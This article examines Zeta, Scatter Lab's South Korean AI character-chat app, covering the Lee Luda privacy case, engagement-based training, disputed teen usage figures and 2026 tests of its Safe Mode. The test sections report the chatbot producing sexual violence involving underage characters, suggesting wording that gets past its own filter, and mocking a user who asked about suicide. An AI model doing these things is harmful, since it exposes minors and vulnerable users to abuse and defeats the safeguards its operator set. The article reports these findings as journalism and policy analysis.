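# Teenagers and sexual roleplay on Zeta, Scatter Lab's AI character-chat app in South Korea

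## Scatter Lab, the Lee Luda scandal and how Zeta works

Zeta (제타) is a South Korean character-chat app, where users exchange texts with an AI that plays a fictional character in a story. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched it in April 2024, and most of its users are in their teens or twenties. Asia Economy's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* and Moon's (2025) *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* reported that journalists who tried the app in 2025 encountered heavy profanity, abusive characters and conversations with sexual undertones. The reports matter because many users are minors, who act in these scenes as well as read them, and because no outside body rated the stories at that time. By November 2026, new iPhone users could no longer download Zeta from Apple's App Store, though they could still use the web version, according to 이 (2026), in *애플 심사 강화에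 다운 막힌 '제타'*.

### The Lee Luda affair

Scatter Lab had been through a national scandal before Zeta. On 23 December 2020 it launched Lee Luda (이루다, also written Iruda), a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Luda's users were also young. According to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*, 85 percent were teenagers.

Some male users soon turned the conversations to sex and shared suggestions for degrading the character. Others got homophobic replies from it, including one that called lesbians disgusting. Scatter Lab suspended the service on 11 January 2021, 19 days after launch, according to DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021). The company conceded that an algorithm that only filters out certain terms could not stop every inappropriate conversation, a problem that recurs with Zeta on a much larger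 scale.

Scatter Lab's lasting legal trouble came from the data used to train Luda. The company also ran Science of Love, an app where users submitted their chats from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service, to get dating advice. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 users of Science of Love and a sister app, Text At. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company had not deleted or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in those messages. Luda picked its replies from a store of 100 million messages by women in their twenties rather than composing them, so a stranger could receive a line that a real woman had typed to someone she knew.

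Scatter Lab argued that users had consented because its terms mentioned "new service development". The commission held that nobody reading those words could have foreseen a chatbot, and on 28 April 2021 it imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for eight violations of the privacy law. The sum combined a penalty surcharge with an administrative fine, according to *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), a note by the law firm Shin & Kim. The company was also accused of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, since none of its services checked users' ages at sign-up.

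Parke (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Intimacies*, treats the abuse and the data problem as connected, because Scatter Lab had built a young female companion from other people's intimate conversations and the product invited one-sided attachment. On that reading, better anonymisation would have fixed only part of the problem with Luda.

Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that, within days of the suspension, the company decided to discard Luda's database and conversation model once the official investigations were over. By then users were organising a lawsuit. Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that about 300 people joined at the start.

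Their case took more than four years. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs, finding that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain clear, meaningful consent. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected the arguments that the company had pseudonymised the data well enough and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research, which would have removed the need for consent. The awards ranged from 100,000 won (about $73) to 400,000 won per person, and Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July, according to Lee (2025) in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as under appeal.

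### From one AI friend to a million characters

Ha Joo-young, Scatter Lab's in-house lawyer, told Moon in an interview for *The Korea Herald*, "We could not afford another mistake." Ha said the company had built new anonymisation processes, brought in outside experts and redefined the product. Jung Ji-su, Zeta's product lead, said the team had expected people to enjoy a slightly wider choice of characters. Users turned out to want to be the protagonist of a continuing story and to write their own characters.

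A story on Zeta starts from a plot, the app's word for a character and opening scenario that one user has written and others can play. In its guide for creators, *Master the Art of Creating*, Scatter Lab asks the writer to describe the story's world and the conversations a player can have in it. The writer also sets the character's appearance, backstory and supporting cast. These settings don't change during the conversation.

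A player then picks a plot, perhaps one that the app recommends because it is popular, and starts typing. The character replies, and the two continue the story in turns. According to Scatter Lab's *Master the Art of Chatting*, players can keep several separate conversations going with the same character, so the same plot can develop differently in each. A Snapshot button generates a picture of the current scene, and a Voice feature reads the character's lines aloud.

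In September 2026 Scatter Lab added a "visual novel mode", which has menus of choices and dice rolls, and changes the character's expression and the background to match the story. 이 (2026), in *스캐터랩 '제타', AI 캐릭터 대화 따라 표정·배경 바뀐다*, reports that creators can now give the AI a reference image and some settings to generate portraits, backgrounds and an introduction for a new plot. Creators can also sell character costumes to other users.

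A scene on Zeta therefore combines a premise, often written by another user, with dialogue that the player writes and the model generates. This makes the app hard to police. Scatter Lab can inspect a plot before anybody plays it, but the scene takes shape only during play, and an innocuous premise can lead almost anywhere.

### School bullies, gang bosses and obsessive lovers

Many of the popular characters are stock figures. Moon describes Su-hyeon, an attractive school bully who insults and humiliates the user's character, a classmate, and Won-ho, a cold and obsessive gang boss for readers who like dark romance. Kwon Seo-hyuk is the tortured male lead of a tragic love story, who insists his love will survive even if someone resets the AI. Scatter Lab had counted more than 56.3 million user interactions with him by February 2025.

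These types come from web novels, the serial fiction that Koreans read on their phones, and from related comics and animation. Scatter Lab has advertised them from the start. Its Korean App Store listing of May 2024, *제타(zeta)*, offered an idol boyfriend obsessed only with the user, a rich younger man and a school bully. The English-language listing, *zeta*, adds contract love affairs with a chief executive, along with "yandere" and "tsundere" relationships. In Japanese fan slang, a yandere is a lover whose devotion becomes dangerous obsession, and a tsundere is hostile on the surface but fond underneath. Readers of these genres therefore expect some possessiveness and cruelty, even in stories written without AI.

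Scatter Lab also uses this ancestry to defend the app. Its *zeta Usage Policy* (2026) places Zeta in a line with comics, films, games, webtoons and web novels, all of which took time to gain social acceptance. Ha said that Scatter Lab takes its content standards from web novels and games. The defence has some merit, because a teenager who may lawfully read about a possessive gang boss is not obviously harmed by chatting with one.

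Lee Chang-ho, a senior researcher at the National Youth Policy Institute, thinks the comparison breaks down because Zeta is interactive. Film viewers watch a violent or erotic scene, Lee told Moon, whereas Zeta users role-play it, which makes it more intense. Lee did not measure that effect. Even if Lee is wrong about intensity, the comparison has a practical weakness, because a rating board can read a whole novel before deciding who should have it but can't review a conversation that hasn't happened yet.

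### Safe Mode and Unlimited Mode

Zeta has two settings. Safe Mode, the default, applies to teenagers and anyone the company has not verified as an adult. It restricts content at the level of "youth-harmful media", a category in South Korean law for material unfit for minors, according to *韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다* (이, 2026). Unlimited Mode permits freer expression, and Scatter Lab promises adults a "more in-depth play experience" there in its usage policy. To enter it, users must pass a separate identity check confirming that they are adults. 이 does not say which form of identification the check uses.

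It is unclear when Unlimited Mode began, but it was running by 14 August 2026, the date of the current usage policy. This uncertainty affects how to interpret the press tests of 2024 and 2025, because a crude reply to an unverified account is much stronger evidence about what teenagers could see than the same reply to a verified adult.

Safe Mode's legal standard also allows stories that are romantic, menacing or suggestive, as long as they fall short of what the law calls harmful to youth. In 2025 Ha compared the company's threshold to that of a film rated 15 and over, and said that Zeta bans users under 14. The app stores' age ratings were lower. The May 2024 listing showed 9+, and by September 2025 both Apple and Google showed 12+.

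In addition to its settings, Zeta uses automatic filters. It had keyword filtering and a three-strikes policy within six months of opening, according to Asia Economy's *'Zeta' with AI Character Conversations Reaches 1 Million Users*. Ha said that no system could be flawless across 2.3 billion conversations a month.

### Spotwrite-1 and the choice between two replies

Zeta generates its text with Spotwrite-1, a language model that Scatter Lab developed in-house. A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Spotwrite-1 is small, which makes each reply cheaper to produce. By running its own model, Scatter Lab also avoids the fees that OpenAI or Google would charge for theirs.

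Scatter Lab keeps retraining Spotwrite-1 on feedback from users, often by showing them two possible replies and asking them to choose one. Jung calls this a "data flywheel", in which more play produces more choices, which are used to make the replies more engaging, which leads to more play. Jung told Moon that accuracy "is not the point" and that what matters is whether a response "feels emotionally engaging".

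Such training could favour romantic or extreme turns, and players' clicks don't record whether a reply was good for a 15-year-old. Suppose a character and a player have quarrelled, and the app offers one reply in which the character calmly apologises and another in which he declares that he cannot live without her. If players pick the declaration 55 times in 100, training on those choices makes declarations somewhat more likely in later conversations. The next pairs of replies come from a model that already favours declarations, so a slight preference among players can become a regular pattern in the replies. The heaviest users probably make the most choices, so their tastes would count for more than those of someone who opens the app once a week.

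All of this is inference from the design. Jung's remarks show what Scatter Lab trains the model towards, but not whether that training made Spotwrite-1 more romantic or more extreme. Players might equally prefer replies that are funnier or that take earlier events in the story into account. The filters also counteract the worst drift. A plot about an obsessive gang boss would produce dark romance even from a model that had never been trained on user preferences. Separating these causes would require running the same plots through versions of the model from before and after the feedback, with the filters unchanged.

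### Revenue, Japan and the United States

Zeta's revenue also depends on engagement. The app lets people chat for free and earns money from advertising, subscriptions that remove the advertising and in-app purchases. Scatter Lab pays for the computing behind every reply, so it loses money on users who chat without seeing enough advertisements. Kim Jong-yoon, the chief executive, told Moon in *The Investor* that "an ad-supported model only works if users stay highly engaged", and gave this as the reason the company concentrates so heavily on fun. Any limit on how long teenagers may play therefore works against both the training signal and the company's revenue.

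In July 2025 Scatter Lab announced its third profitable quarter in a row, with recent quarterly sales of about 5.2 billion won and an operating margin of 17 percent, according to Financial News' *Scatter Lab, Achieves Profit for 3 Consecutive Quarters* (2025). Zeta had turned a profit seven months after its launch. Through November 2025 the company took in 22.9 billion won ($15.6 million) and made an operating profit of 2.6 billion won. Its margin of about 11 percent was lower than the one announced in July, but the company had nearly collapsed in 2021 and was now profitable.

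Much of Zeta's growth now comes from abroad. The app reached Japan in May 2024, a month after it opened in Korea, and Scatter Lab says it succeeded there without major localisation. Its monthly revenue in Japan passed 1.1 billion won for the first time in December 2025, and Scatter Lab forecast more than 20 billion won for 2026, according to DigitalToday (2026). In a 2026 job advert, *Global Marketer wanted for the Japanese market*, Scatter Lab put its marketing budget in Japan at over 1 billion won a month, close to the app's revenue there in December 2025. The company also said in the advert that more than 60 percent of its total revenue came from overseas.

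Scatter Lab then brought Zeta to the United States, starting with a closed beta open only to selected users. The company expected ads to pay more in North America, which would help because most people use the app for free. By September 2026 Zeta was running in all three countries, and Scatter Lab counted more than 13 million sign-ups worldwide since launch.

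## Usage figures and surveys: how many teenagers use Zeta, and for how long

The 13 million sign-ups include people who tried Zeta once and never came back. Monthly active users, the number of people who open an app at least once in a given month, are a better measure of its audience. Scatter Lab and two Korean measurement services, Mobile Index and WiseApp, have each counted Zeta's users. Their counts differ widely, especially in the number of teenagers.

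### A quarter of users or more than half

The best-known figure dates from October 2024, when Scatter Lab announced that a million people had joined Zeta since its launch. According to Asia Economy, 87 percent of them were in their teens or twenties, 7 percent in their thirties and 6 percent 40 or older. The company gave Moon the same 87 percent in September 2025. Two months later, *Gen Z picks Zeta* (Jie, 2025) put the share at nearly 90 percent of users worldwide.

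This figure combines teenagers with people in their twenties, so it can't show that most users are minors. It would be the same whether teenagers were 60 percent of users or 25 percent, as long as people in their twenties made up the rest of the combined share. It does show that few users are over 30.

Moon reported about 900,000 monthly users in August 2025, with a majority "estimated to be under 20". Moon does not say who made the estimate, and Scatter Lab did not disclose the exact share.

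Two figures from 2026 contradict each other. Mobile Index, which belongs to the data firm IGAWorks, counted 923,956 teenagers on Zeta in August, or 58.3 percent of the app's monthly users, according to 이 (2026), in *'AI 친구' 찾는 10대 수십만명…청소년 보호 입법 첫발*. Scatter Lab told the lawmaker Hwang Jung-a that Zeta had 1.48 million monthly users at the end of September and that 380,000 of them, or about 26 percent, were 19 or under, as 강 (2026) reported for the Asia News Agency.

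| Date | Who counted | Users | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Scatter Lab | 1 million since launch | 87% in their teens or twenties |
| August 2025 | Scatter Lab | About 900,000 a month | Majority "estimated" under 20, exact share undisclosed |
| August 2026 | Mobile Index | About 1.58 million a month (implied by the teenage share) | 58.3% teenagers (923,956) |
| September 2026 | Scatter Lab | 1.48 million a month | About 26% aged 19 or under (380,000) |

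Mobile Index and Scatter Lab give similar user totals for 2026, so the dispute is mostly about users' ages. Mobile Index counts about 540,000 more teenagers.

Growth among adults alone can't explain how a teenage majority in 2025 became a minority in 2026. A majority of 900,000 is at least 450,000 teenagers, so their number would also have had to fall by at least 70,000 while the number of adults more than doubled. Mobile Index recorded rapid growth among teenagers for much of that period, from 714,390 in January 2026 to the August figure. Adult growth also can't explain a gap between two counts taken a month apart.

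Users abroad don't explain the gap with Mobile Index either. 강 does not say whether the 1.48 million include users in Japan and the United States, both of which had overtaken South Korea in monthly downloads of Zeta by March 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported by DigitalToday (2026). Including older users from those countries would lower the percentage of teenagers but not their number. If some of the 380,000 teenagers live abroad, the Korean count is even smaller and the gap is wider.

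The remaining possible explanation is how Scatter Lab and Mobile Index assign ages. Scatter Lab presumably relies on the age a user enters, at least for people who haven't passed the adult identity check, and some teenagers will have entered a false one. This would explain the whole gap only if nearly three in five of the teenagers Mobile Index counts were posing as adults, and they would then make up about half of Scatter Lab's adult users. That many seems unlikely, since entering a false age doesn't open Unlimited Mode. Children under 14 have the clearest reason to lie because Zeta bans them, but they only need to claim to be 14. Mobile Index's ages may also be wrong, and the press reports don't explain how it determines them.

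WiseApp's data suggest a lower share. Its ranking for February 2026 lists the five apps with the highest proportion of young users, among apps with at least a million monthly users. The study app Classcard came first with 43 percent, and the fifth app had 37.7 percent (DigitalToday, 2026). Zeta is not on the list, although WiseApp had counted about three million users for it in June 2025. Unless WiseApp left Zeta out for some other reason, it must have put the app's teenage share below 38 percent.

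The company's 380,000 is best treated as a rough minimum, because adults have little reason to pose as teenagers. It includes some 19-year-olds, although 이 notes that the Youth Protection Act covers only people under 19. Moon gives South Korea's population aged 12 to 19 as about 3.6 million. The two counts for 2026 suggest that hundreds of thousands of them, between one in ten and one in four, open Zeta in a given month. The claim that most users are teenagers is unproven, because it depends on Mobile Index and on the unattributed estimate from 2025.

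The figures on users' sex are older and less detailed. Scatter Lab said in October 2024 that 65 percent of users were female, and repeated the number to Moon in 2025. Jung, the product lead, had a "hunch" that women prefer stories told in text and write longer messages. The company has not broken the figure down by age, so the share of girls among teenage users may differ.

### Hours on the app

The claim that South Koreans spend more time on Zeta than on ChatGPT comes from WiseApp, which estimated that they spent 52.48 million hours on Zeta and 42.54 million on ChatGPT in June 2025. According to Jie, the October totals were 73.62 million hours for Zeta, 48.28 million for ChatGPT and 8.98 million for Crack, Zeta's Korean rival. Jie writes that WiseApp's analysis covers 51.2 million Android and iPhone users. That is close to South Korea's entire population, so it is probably the number of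 people WiseApp's estimates represent, not the number whose phones it observes directly.

A third total, 110 million hours, came out in the National Assembly audit, the yearly hearings in which lawmakers question ministries and regulators. The lawmaker Lee Ju-hee dated it to February 2026 and said it was more than twice ChatGPT's, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 제타·SNS 청소년 보호부터 인앱결제까지⋯플랫폼 책임 도마(종합)*. 최 and 장 (2026), in *'관계형 AI'에 빠져든 1020… 과몰입·유해 대화 노출 주의보*, credit the same total to data released by another lawmaker, Kim Woo-young. Neither article names the firm that measured it or says whether it covers app use alone. The total would fit WiseApp's series, which rose by 40 percent between June and October 2025 and would have risen by another 49 percent by February, so WiseApp is a likely but unconfirmed source.

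The June 2025 figures cover only mobile apps, as Moon points out. This probably makes Zeta's use look higher relative to ChatGPT's than it is, since many people use ChatGPT on a computer at work or school. The figures also miss some of Zeta's own users. Its website passed a million monthly visitors worldwide at the end of 2025, according to the Sensor Tower data. App-only counts will miss more people from now on, because new iPhone users have had to use the web version since 7 November 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] '19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐*.

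### Seventeen hours a month or nearly three hours a day

WiseApp counted 3.04 million Zeta users in June 2025. They spent 52.48 million hours in the app that month, which works out to 17.3 hours each, or about 35 minutes a day. Yet Mobile Index reported an average of 2 hours 46 minutes a day for the same month, longer than for YouTube, TikTok or Instagram.

The two averages can both be right if Mobile Index counts only the days on which a person opens the app. At 2 hours 46 minutes a day, 17.3 hours is a little over six days of use. The average user would then spend nearly three hours on Zeta once or twice a week rather than every day.

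The other possibility is that the two services' samples differ, and there is good reason to doubt WiseApp's count of users. It is more than three times the 900,000 that Scatter Lab reported for August 2025. WiseApp's count covers only people who opened the app in South Korea in June, yet it equals about 78 percent of the just over 3.9 million people who, according to Jie, had ever signed up in any country by late May. Few free apps keep that large a share of their users.

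If Zeta had 900,000 users instead, the same 52.48 million hours would come to 58 hours each, or about 21 days of use at Mobile Index's daily average, which amounts to a daily habit. But if WiseApp's sample contains too many Zeta users, its total hours are probably too high as well. If the real audience was 900,000 and each person did use the app for 17.3 hours, the total would be about 15.6 million hours, far below ChatGPT's.

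Combining hours from one source with user counts from another can produce implausible averages. Mobile Index put Zeta's average monthly audience in the first half of 2026 at 1.29 million. If those users accounted for all of February's 110 million hours, they would have averaged about three hours a day each, including people who opened the app only once that month. The hours and user counts almost certainly come from different samples.

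Zeta's lead over ChatGPT in total hours is therefore less certain than it appears from the headlines. There is better evidence that its users play for a long time. In WiseApp's data, the average Zeta user spent 17.3 hours on the app in June 2025, compared with 2.3 hours for the average ChatGPT user. Scatter Lab's records, which don't depend on a sample, also show long use. The company reported an average of 130 minutes a day in October 2024, and said that users had typed about 970 million messages that September. Even if all of the first million members were still active, they would have averaged about 32 messages a day each. Roughly 90 million of the messages went to a single character, the school bully Su-hyeon.

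These averages are a poor guide to a typical user's playing time, because a few people play far more than the rest. Jung told Moon that some had spent more than 1,000 hours with one character over eight months, or about four hours a day. Zeta's higher average than YouTube's is also less surprising than it sounds. YouTube had 48.13 million monthly users on average in 2025, according to The Financial News' *The app that beat KakaoTalk and was used by 93% of Koreans* (2026), including many who watch one clip and leave, while Zeta attracts a much smaller group who have chosen to play long stories.

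None of these usage times are specific to teenagers. Mobile Index's average of 2 hours 46 minutes covers users of all ages, and teenagers might play for more or less time than people in their twenties. Scatter Lab plans to limit teenagers to three hours a day, according to 이. If teenagers' average is near the overall one, an ordinary day's play would fit within that limit. The totals also combine every kind of story, so they don't show how much time users spend on romance or sex.

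### Two surveys about chatbots in general

The National Youth Policy Institute, a government-funded body, surveyed 5,778 middle and high school pupils in early 2024. Of these, 67.9 percent had used generative AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Teenagers Using 'Generative AI'... Decline in Educational Experience ↓*. Pupils also rated how much they had been taught about how AI works, how to use it, privacy and copyright, and how to spot bias and errors. Their average ratings ranged from 2.19 to 2.33 on a four-point scale, below the midpoint of 2.5.

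Lee Chang-ho, whose team ran the survey, told Moon that most pupils used generative AI for about 30 minutes a day, mainly for homework. Lee called Zeta the clear outlier. The contrast is probably real, but the survey is a poor way to measure it. Zeta opened in April 2024, so pupils questioned early that year are unlikely to have described using it. The survey also relied on pupils' own estimates of their time, whereas Mobile Index measured app use more than a year later. And the survey averaged over everyone who used AI, while Mobile Index's figure covers only Zeta users.

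In a more recent survey, the children's charity Green Umbrella (초록우산) questioned 3,300 young people aged 14 and over across the country in March 2026 (April, according to a National Assembly Research Service report). Of these, 94.4 percent had used an AI chatbot, and 75.3 percent of those users had acted on a chatbot's answer or seriously considered doing so. About a third of all respondents had confided in a chatbot when struggling or depressed.

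The charity also found that, averaged across risky subjects such as self-harm, suicide, violence, illegal acts and sex, about 6 percent of respondents had asked a chatbot about each one, and 52 percent of those who asked had received an answer. Lee Ju-hee cited the second figure at the October hearing but described the replies as "specific answers", according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이주희 "청소년 AI 챗봇 제타, 보호장치 시급"…김종철 "법 개정·보완 노력*. 이's account of the survey mentions only answers. The difference matters because a reply to a question about suicide might give dangerous detail or a helpline number. Six percent of 3,300 is about 200 people, so the 52 percent represents roughly 100 respondents for an average subject.

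When Green Umbrella asked young people which protection they most needed, 39.7 percent chose limits on entering personal information and 28.9 percent chose blocking dangerous questions and answers. Only 6.2 percent chose time limits. These answers suggest that young people worry more about the content of their conversations with chatbots than about how long they spend on them, though the answers don't establish which measure would work best.

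Neither survey can show how teenagers use Zeta, because both cover chatbots in general. Asking ChatGPT a question about sex is different from playing a sexual scene with a fictional character. The lawmakers and reporters who cite these surveys don't cite any study of Zeta's own users. Scatter Lab is in the best position to provide this information because it knows the ages users give, the plots they choose and how long they play, but the figures it has released so far don't show how the three are related.

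## Tests of what Zeta says to users

The evidence about what Zeta says to users comes from tests by two newspapers in 2025 and by two lawmakers' offices and a regulator in 2026. Only the test by the office of lawmaker Hwang Jung-a both named Zeta and used the setting that applies to teenagers. The office obtained scenes of sexual violence against characters set as minors.

### A 12+ rating and a 15+ standard

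In 2025, Zeta was rated 12+ in the app stores, but Scatter Lab's rules were stricter, with a minimum age of 14 and a content standard likened to a 15+ film. Parents who relied on the rating would have thought the app suitable for 12-year-olds, whom the company banned. By June 2026, the rating in Apple's store was 13+, and Scatter Lab declared "infrequent" profanity, mature themes and "sexual content or nudity" in the listing.

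Moon pointed out that films and games in South Korea go through third-party review but AI chat services do not. Scatter Lab therefore wrote the standard for its own app, applied it and judged whether the app complied. Lee Sun-goo, who teaches science and technology policy at Yonsei University, told Moon that privacy law had been enough to punish the company over Lee Luda, but the country had no framework for sexualised roleplay or blurred emotional boundaries.

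The film comparison also allows a wide range of content. Films for 15-year-olds often contain swearing, crime and suggestive scenes, so testers can find something unpleasant on Zeta without showing that Scatter Lab broke its own rule.

### Press tests in 2025

A reporter for Asia Economy downloaded Zeta in April 2025 and chatted with several characters. The reporter found the stories absorbing and felt the urge to keep chatting when there was work to do, but also often encountered swearing and vulgar language. One character, whose name identified her as a stalker, hid a camera in a men's changing room. Another was a runaway girl who could follow the user home.

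Asia Economy doesn't report anything sexual in the runaway story, so the objection is to its premise. Both characters' names showed what the stories were about, so Scatter Lab could have spotted them before anyone played. The company already had a keyword filter by then. Either the filter missed these plots or, more likely, the company considered them acceptable fiction.

The reporter also typed profanity into Naver Webtoon's character chat and into ChatGPT. The Webtoon character objected to the language, and ChatGPT asked whether something was bothering the user. This shows that a character-chat service can discourage swearing if its maker wants it to. The results aren't directly comparable with Zeta's, though, because on Zeta the reporter was describing the characters' own language, in roles that often call for rudeness, and nobody had asked ChatGPT to play such a role.

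Moon's test for *The Korea Herald*, published in September 2025, was more relevant to sexual roleplay. Moon subscribed to the ad-free version and talked to Ha-rin, a shy transfer student who warms to the user only in private chats and sends messages late at night. Moon found it easy to nudge her into erotic exchanges, which had obvious sexual undertones but never became explicit pornography. In a separate scene, the school bully Su-hyeon used strong profanity.

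The exchanges with Ha-rin may have met a 15+ standard, since films with that rating can be suggestive too. Moon doesn't give Ha-rin's age, but if she is a school pupil, an erotic scene with her is objectionable even when it isn't explicit.

Neither newspaper says whether its account had passed an adult identity check, and a paid subscription does not prove a user's age. It is therefore unclear whether a 15-year-old's account would have allowed the same scenes.

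### Sexual violence in Safe Mode

Hwang's office ran its own test in Safe Mode without adult verification, so it had the same protections as a teenage user. The press reported the test on 11 and 12 October 2026. According to 강, in stories with underage characters, the app generated dialogue depicting sexual violence and sexual exploitation, followed by threats that used the abuse as leverage.

The filter often worked, blocking about 200 messages during the test, but Hwang's office kept trying, and some messages that should have been blocked got through. After a block, the AI sometimes suggested wording that might get past the filter and continued the harmful story. The office has kept the details secret to prevent misuse.

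강 doesn't report how many problem messages got through, so nobody can work out how good the filter was. It stopped about 95 percent of them if 10 got through, but only two-thirds if 100 did.

Scatter Lab had announced a three-strikes policy by October 2024, Asia Economy reported, yet the office was able to continue long after the third of its 200 blocks. The policy may have covered only the plots that creators publish, or the office may have spread its attempts over many accounts. After the test, Scatter Lab introduced escalating restrictions on users who repeatedly attempt harmful conversations, which suggests that such attempts previously carried few consequences.

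The most serious part of the finding is probably that the AI helps players evade the filter. Zeta uses one model to write the story and another to detect harmful dialogue. If the writing model will produce a forbidden scene and also help a player whose message has been blocked, only the detector can stop the scene, and it has to catch every version. Scatter Lab's response supports this reading, since the company promised to change how the AI generates dialogue so that it refuses requests to get around the filter.

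Outsiders can't repeat the test because its method is secret, but they hardly need to, since Scatter Lab accepted the result. The company said it took seriously that harmful conversations had arisen in a setting open to people without adult verification. A day before 강's article, Edaily's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026) also described sexually harmful dialogue involving underage characters. It almost certainly concerned the same test, so it doesn't count as a second finding.

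### Mocking replies to talk of suicide

At a hearing on 12 October, the lawmaker Kim Sun-min presented a test of how Zeta responds to talk of suicide. Kim's office had used an account without adult verification and switched on the protection mode for teenagers. When the user asked whether they ought to die, the character mocked them for bringing it up again. Later, the AI generated scenes of the user's death and of people mourning, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] AI 캐릭터챗, 보호모드 켜도 '자살 조롱'*.

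Kim was criticising Zeta, Crack and Bias, and 안 and 서 don't say which of them produced these replies. They call the protective setting "Safe Mode", which is Zeta's name for it. That suggests the app was Zeta, but they may be using the term for any such setting. Edaily's report of the same day attributes the dialogue only to character-chat services popular with teenagers. The result is therefore evidence about this kind of app, and possibly about Zeta.

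Zeta does have a feature meant for this situation. When it repeatedly detects expressions related to suicide or self-harm, it directs the user to a professional counselling service, according to a report from the day of the hearing. A single question might therefore not trigger the notice, and the notice would not necessarily change the character's reply.

Kim also doesn't say which character the office was chatting with. A cruel answer would fit a school bully, and a player who wanted a bleak drama might have expected it. But a teenager who typed the same question in earnest would get the same answer. If the app can't tell these users apart, it will sometimes either interrupt a story or mock someone who is suicidal, and interrupting a story does far less harm.

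### The content review commission's findings

The content review commission (방송미디어통신심의위원회), which reviews online content and can classify it as harmful to youth, monitored AI chat services and presented the results to 15 operators on 21 October 2026. According to *AI 채팅서 성적 대화·선정적 캐릭터 확산...11월 심의* (박, 2026), the commission found characters whose images, profiles or scenarios showed too much of the body or hinted at sexual acts. It also found that some AIs answered suggestive messages with detailed descriptions of nudity and sex.

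박 doesn't name any service, and 이, writing on 17 November, attributes the findings to "some services". By then the commission had sent advance notice of a review to several operators, including Scatter Lab and Wrtn, the maker of Crack. The commission was therefore considering a case against Zeta but had not reached a decision, and the notice doesn't show that the images or conversations came from Zeta.

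The two articles also don't describe the accounts that the commission used. Some of what it saw may have come from areas reserved for verified adults, where a sexual scene between adult characters is not a child protection problem as long as the age check works. The commission evidently doubted that age checks always work. It asked operators to separate adult material clearly from the rest and to verify ages by mobile phone or similar means instead of letting users type in an age.

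The findings on images and profiles add to the other tests because a company can check a portrait or character description before publishing it. An operator that leaves sexualised portraits where teenagers can see them can't blame the unpredictability of AI conversation. The commission said that the degree of harm varied with the operator's choice of model and with how characters and scenarios were set up, both of which the operator controls.

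### How often teenagers see such scenes

All of these tests were small, and in the ones that produced the worst results, the testers were looking for problems. None of the testers reported how many conversations it took to get a given result. The tests show what the apps can produce, but not how often teenagers come across it.

How much the testers' effort matters depends on the claim. If Scatter Lab claimed that Safe Mode prevents sexual violence involving underage characters, one counterexample would refute it, however hard the testers had to work. If a critic claimed that teenagers on Zeta routinely see such scenes, Hwang's test would be weak evidence, since few users would persist through 200 blocks. The testers were also adults with limited time, so they may have missed failures that players who spend hours a day on the app could come across.

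Scatter Lab's answer, given by its lawyer, Ha, is that no filter could be flawless across 2.3 billion conversations a month. The company reported 900,000 monthly users at the time, which works out to about 85 conversations per user per day, so Ha was probably counting single exchanges rather than whole stories.

The arithmetic supports Ha's point but is not very reassuring. Nobody outside the company knows the real failure rate, but if one exchange in 100,000 went wrong, there would still be 23,000 failures a month. Such a rate can also make the filter sound better than it is, because most exchanges never come near forbidden material. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 does, or 2.3 million a month, and the filter stops 99 percent of those. The remaining 1 percent is again 23,000, so a filter that fails in one of every 100 difficult cases can accurately be described as failing once in 100,000 exchanges.

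The number of users who see a failure also depends on how the failures are distributed. If 23,000 failures were spread evenly over 900,000 people, about one user in 40 would see one each month. If a thousand determined players caused 23 each, nearly everyone else would see none. The worst material seems closer to the second pattern, given how much effort Hwang's office needed to get it. Moon's experience with Ha-rin suggests that milder erotic scenes take much less effort and are probably more common.

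The evidence about verbal abuse is firmer. Su-hyeon, the character Moon saw swear at the user, was already one of the most heavily used in 2024. Unless the character's manner changed completely over the following year, a great many users have read insults and profanity on Zeta without trying to get around a filter. This is hard to reconcile with the app's store listing, which calls profanity infrequent.

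Outsiders have little chance of measuring any of these rates. Scatter Lab promises in its App Store listing that conversations with characters are confidential. The lawmaker Lee Ju-hee complained at the October hearing that such conversations take place between a child and an AI alone, beyond the control of parents and teachers, as 안 and 서 reported. Complaints are a poor substitute for measurement, because the 119 about AI character chat that Kim Sun-min counted cover more than one service, and a teenager who has gone looking for a forbidden scene is unlikely to report finding it.

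### Writing a scene and watching one

Even with perfect figures, people would disagree about which scenes count as failures. If the youth researcher Lee Chang-ho is right that playing a scene is more intense than watching one, Zeta needs a stricter standard than the films and novels Scatter Lab compares it to.

Lee's case is strongest where Zeta differs noticeably from a book. Unlike a teenager watching a violent film, a player may have to decide what the attacker does next and put it into words. The character answers the player personally, and the scene has no fixed ending. Lee told Moon that teenagers use Zeta as a companion and "cannot tell where the algorithm ends and their own feelings begin".

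One of Moon's examples fits this worry. In screenshots that users shared, someone reminds Kwon Seo-hyuk, the tragic romantic lead, that he is an AI, and he replies that he wishes he were a real person. Scatter Lab always shows a notice on the play screen that the other party is an AI, according to 이. But the character can make that fact part of the romance, whereas the hero of a novel can't respond when a reader remembers that the story is made up.

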